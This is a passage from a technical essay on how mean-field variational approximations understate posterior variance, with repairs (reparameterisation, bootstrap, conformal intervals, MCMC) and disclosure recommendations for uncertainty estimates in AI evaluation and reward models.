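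Changing the parameters is sometimes simpler than changing the family. In the example with correlation 0.9, the sum and the difference of the two parameters are independent, so a mean-field fit to those two quantities is exact. The Eight Schools fit also improves if the model describes each school by its distance from the overall mean, measured in units of the spread between schools. This change lowered k-hat from 1.00 to 0.64 in Yao and colleagues' fits and cut the error in the standard deviations from 1.1 to 0.03 in Huggins and colleagues' fits. The original fit had overstated, rather than understated, the variance of the school effects.

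### Other divergences

Expectation propagation is meant to minimise the forward KL, whose minimiser has the right marginal variances when the posterior and q are Gaussian. The algorithm replaces each term of the likelihood with a simple approximate factor, then updates the factors one at a time. In each update, it puts the exact term back in place of its factor, computes the mean and variance of the resulting distribution, and chooses a new factor that gives q the same mean and variance. These local updates do not necessarily minimise the overall forward KL, and they may not converge.

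Stephenson and Broderick, in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, show that expectation propagation can understate variance, although many textbooks describe it as overstating variance. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to 100 points. The approximation covered only one of the posterior's two peaks when the true centres were 2 and 5, and lay between the peaks when the centres were 2 and 2.25. Missing a peak was harmless here because the two peaks differed only in how the clusters were labelled, but it could matter in other models.

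A Rényi divergence with an index of 2 penalises narrow approximations even more strongly. For the posterior with correlation 0.9, minimising it over factorised Gaussians gives a variance of 1.43, which overstates the true variance of 1. Estimates of this divergence depend on squared importance ratios, so a few extreme draws can dominate them. If the posterior has the tails of a Student t distribution, the divergence is infinite for every Gaussian q, so Huggins and colleagues use a heavy-tailed q instead. Even when the divergence is finite, Margossian and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies, and no factorised fit has the right variance for both a parameter and a difference between correlated parameters.

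### Bootstraps

Han and Yang recover the spread by refitting the mean-field approximation several hundred times. For each refit, they multiply each observation's log-likelihood by a new random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and keep only the fitted mean. The distribution of these means replaces the mean-field posterior. The refits are independent, so with enough machines they take little longer than one fit.

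Han and Yang tested this on 500 points from a mixture of three Gaussians. The table gives average lengths of 95% intervals for the middle cluster's centre. The reference is the Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC.

| Distance between neighbouring centres | Gibbs sampler | Mean-field | Weighted bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.848 | 0.304 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.303 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.303 | 0.322 |

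The mean-field intervals have the same length whether or not the clusters overlap, while the bootstrap intervals follow the reference closely. When the three centres coincide, the theory behind the bootstrap no longer holds, and the bootstrap interval for this cluster was 17% shorter than the sampler's.

The theory also requires data that inform every parameter, which the safety examples often lack. In a direction that only the prior constrains, every refit returns the prior mean, so the bootstrap spread is zero. For the reward head with two features that always rose together, the bootstrap would give the padded answer a variance of 0 instead of 1, which is worse than the mean-field value of 0.077. In the Rasch example with 100 items and a vague prior, only the prior fixes the overall level. The bootstrap standard deviation of an ability would be about 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the mean-field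 fit and 0.29 for the exact posterior.

In educational testing, Xiao and colleagues usually got their least biased standard errors from a bootstrap. Statistical models in that field often fix the students' average ability, which sets the level of the scale. With ten AI models and only a weak prior, a bootstrap that simulates answers from the fitted abilities and difficulties would miss the same uncertainty as the weighted bootstrap.

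A bootstrap around a biased estimate inherits the bias. In *A Note on Improving Variational Estimation for Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Ma, Ouyang and colleagues address this problem for item discriminations, which Gaussian variational expectation-maximisation can estimate badly when the abilities are highly correlated and the sample is not large. After the ordinary fit has converged, they draw several ability values for each student and average the importance ratios before taking the logarithm. This gives a tighter lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the bound approaches the true log-likelihood as the number of draws grows. They then adjust the item parameters by gradient ascent on this bound. In their simulations, the method corrected the bias with a modest increase in computing time. It improves the point estimates, but the standard errors still need a separate method.

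### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals without examining the posterior. The developer takes calibration cases, which have known outcomes and played no part in the fit, and divides the size of each prediction error by the reported standard deviation. For 95% intervals, the developer finds the value that about 95% of these ratios stay below and multiplies the reported standard deviation of each new case by it to get the interval's half-width. Even if the model and the approximation are both wrong, the resulting intervals have at least 95% coverage on average, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information.

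An optimiser breaks this condition by searching for unusual answers. In the two-feature example, the mean-field standard deviation is 0.28 for both answers, but the correct value is 0.20 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the padded one. A multiplier that corrected the ordinary answer would also reduce the padded answer's standard deviation to 0.20, worsening a serious understatement. The method also needs observed outcomes. Developers can observe which answer a judge prefers, but not an AI model's ability or an answer's true reward.

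### What is feasible for each kind of model

The three columns below stand for a Rasch model with the dimensions of RIDE's data, a linear reward head on the smallest Qwen3 model, and a BLoB adapter on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Repair | 35 models and 2,000 items | Reward head, 1,024 weights | Adapter, 1.6 million random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fit with MCMC | feasible | feasible | no published example found |
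| Linear response | feasible, since items are linked only through the 35 abilities | feasible | at most for a few chosen predictions |
| Full covariance | about 2 million entries | about 525,000 entries | about 1.3 trillion entries |
| Weighted bootstrap | feasible, but misses the level of the scale | feasible, but misses directions absent from the data | hundreds of fine-tuning runs |
| Importance weighting | unreliable, with k above 0.9 | unreliable if features rise and fall together | unlikely to work in so many dimensions |

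The simplest repair for the first two models is to replace the mean-field approximation with sampling, which should take minutes or hours. Linear response is a good alternative if the evaluator has to refit often.

Understated variance is hardest to detect and repair in the adapter. Linear response could in principle give the variance of a single prediction without storing H, because conjugate gradient methods need only products of H with a vector. But each prediction needs its own calculation, every product requires a pass over the training data, and stochastic training may not end close enough to an optimum. A more practical check is to make only a few hundred quantities random, as ScalaBL does, and compare the variational fit with MCMC on that smaller problem, although this would test the method on a related posterior rather than the adapter's own.

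### What to disclose

Readers can judge the spread of an approximate posterior only if its users publish enough to test it. At a minimum, a safety report should state:

- which quantities have a distribution, which ones the fit holds fixed, and which correlations the approximation leaves out;
- the divergence, the priors, and any temperature, KL weight or effective sample size, with the reason for each choice;
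- the exact quantity on which the decision depends, such as one ability, a gap between two abilities or the probability of crossing a threshold, because the error differs between them;
- a comparison with a reference posterior for that quantity, or its coverage in simulations, with the size of the test problem and the number of repetitions;
- k-hat, and whether fits from different starting points agreed;
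- the data behind any later rescaling, and how those cases differ from the ones the system will face.

The developers should also release the fitted means and variances, the code for the log joint density and, where privacy allows, the data. An outsider could then compute k-hat in minutes for a small model, apply the linear-response correction, and recalculate the reported probability with the corrected variance.
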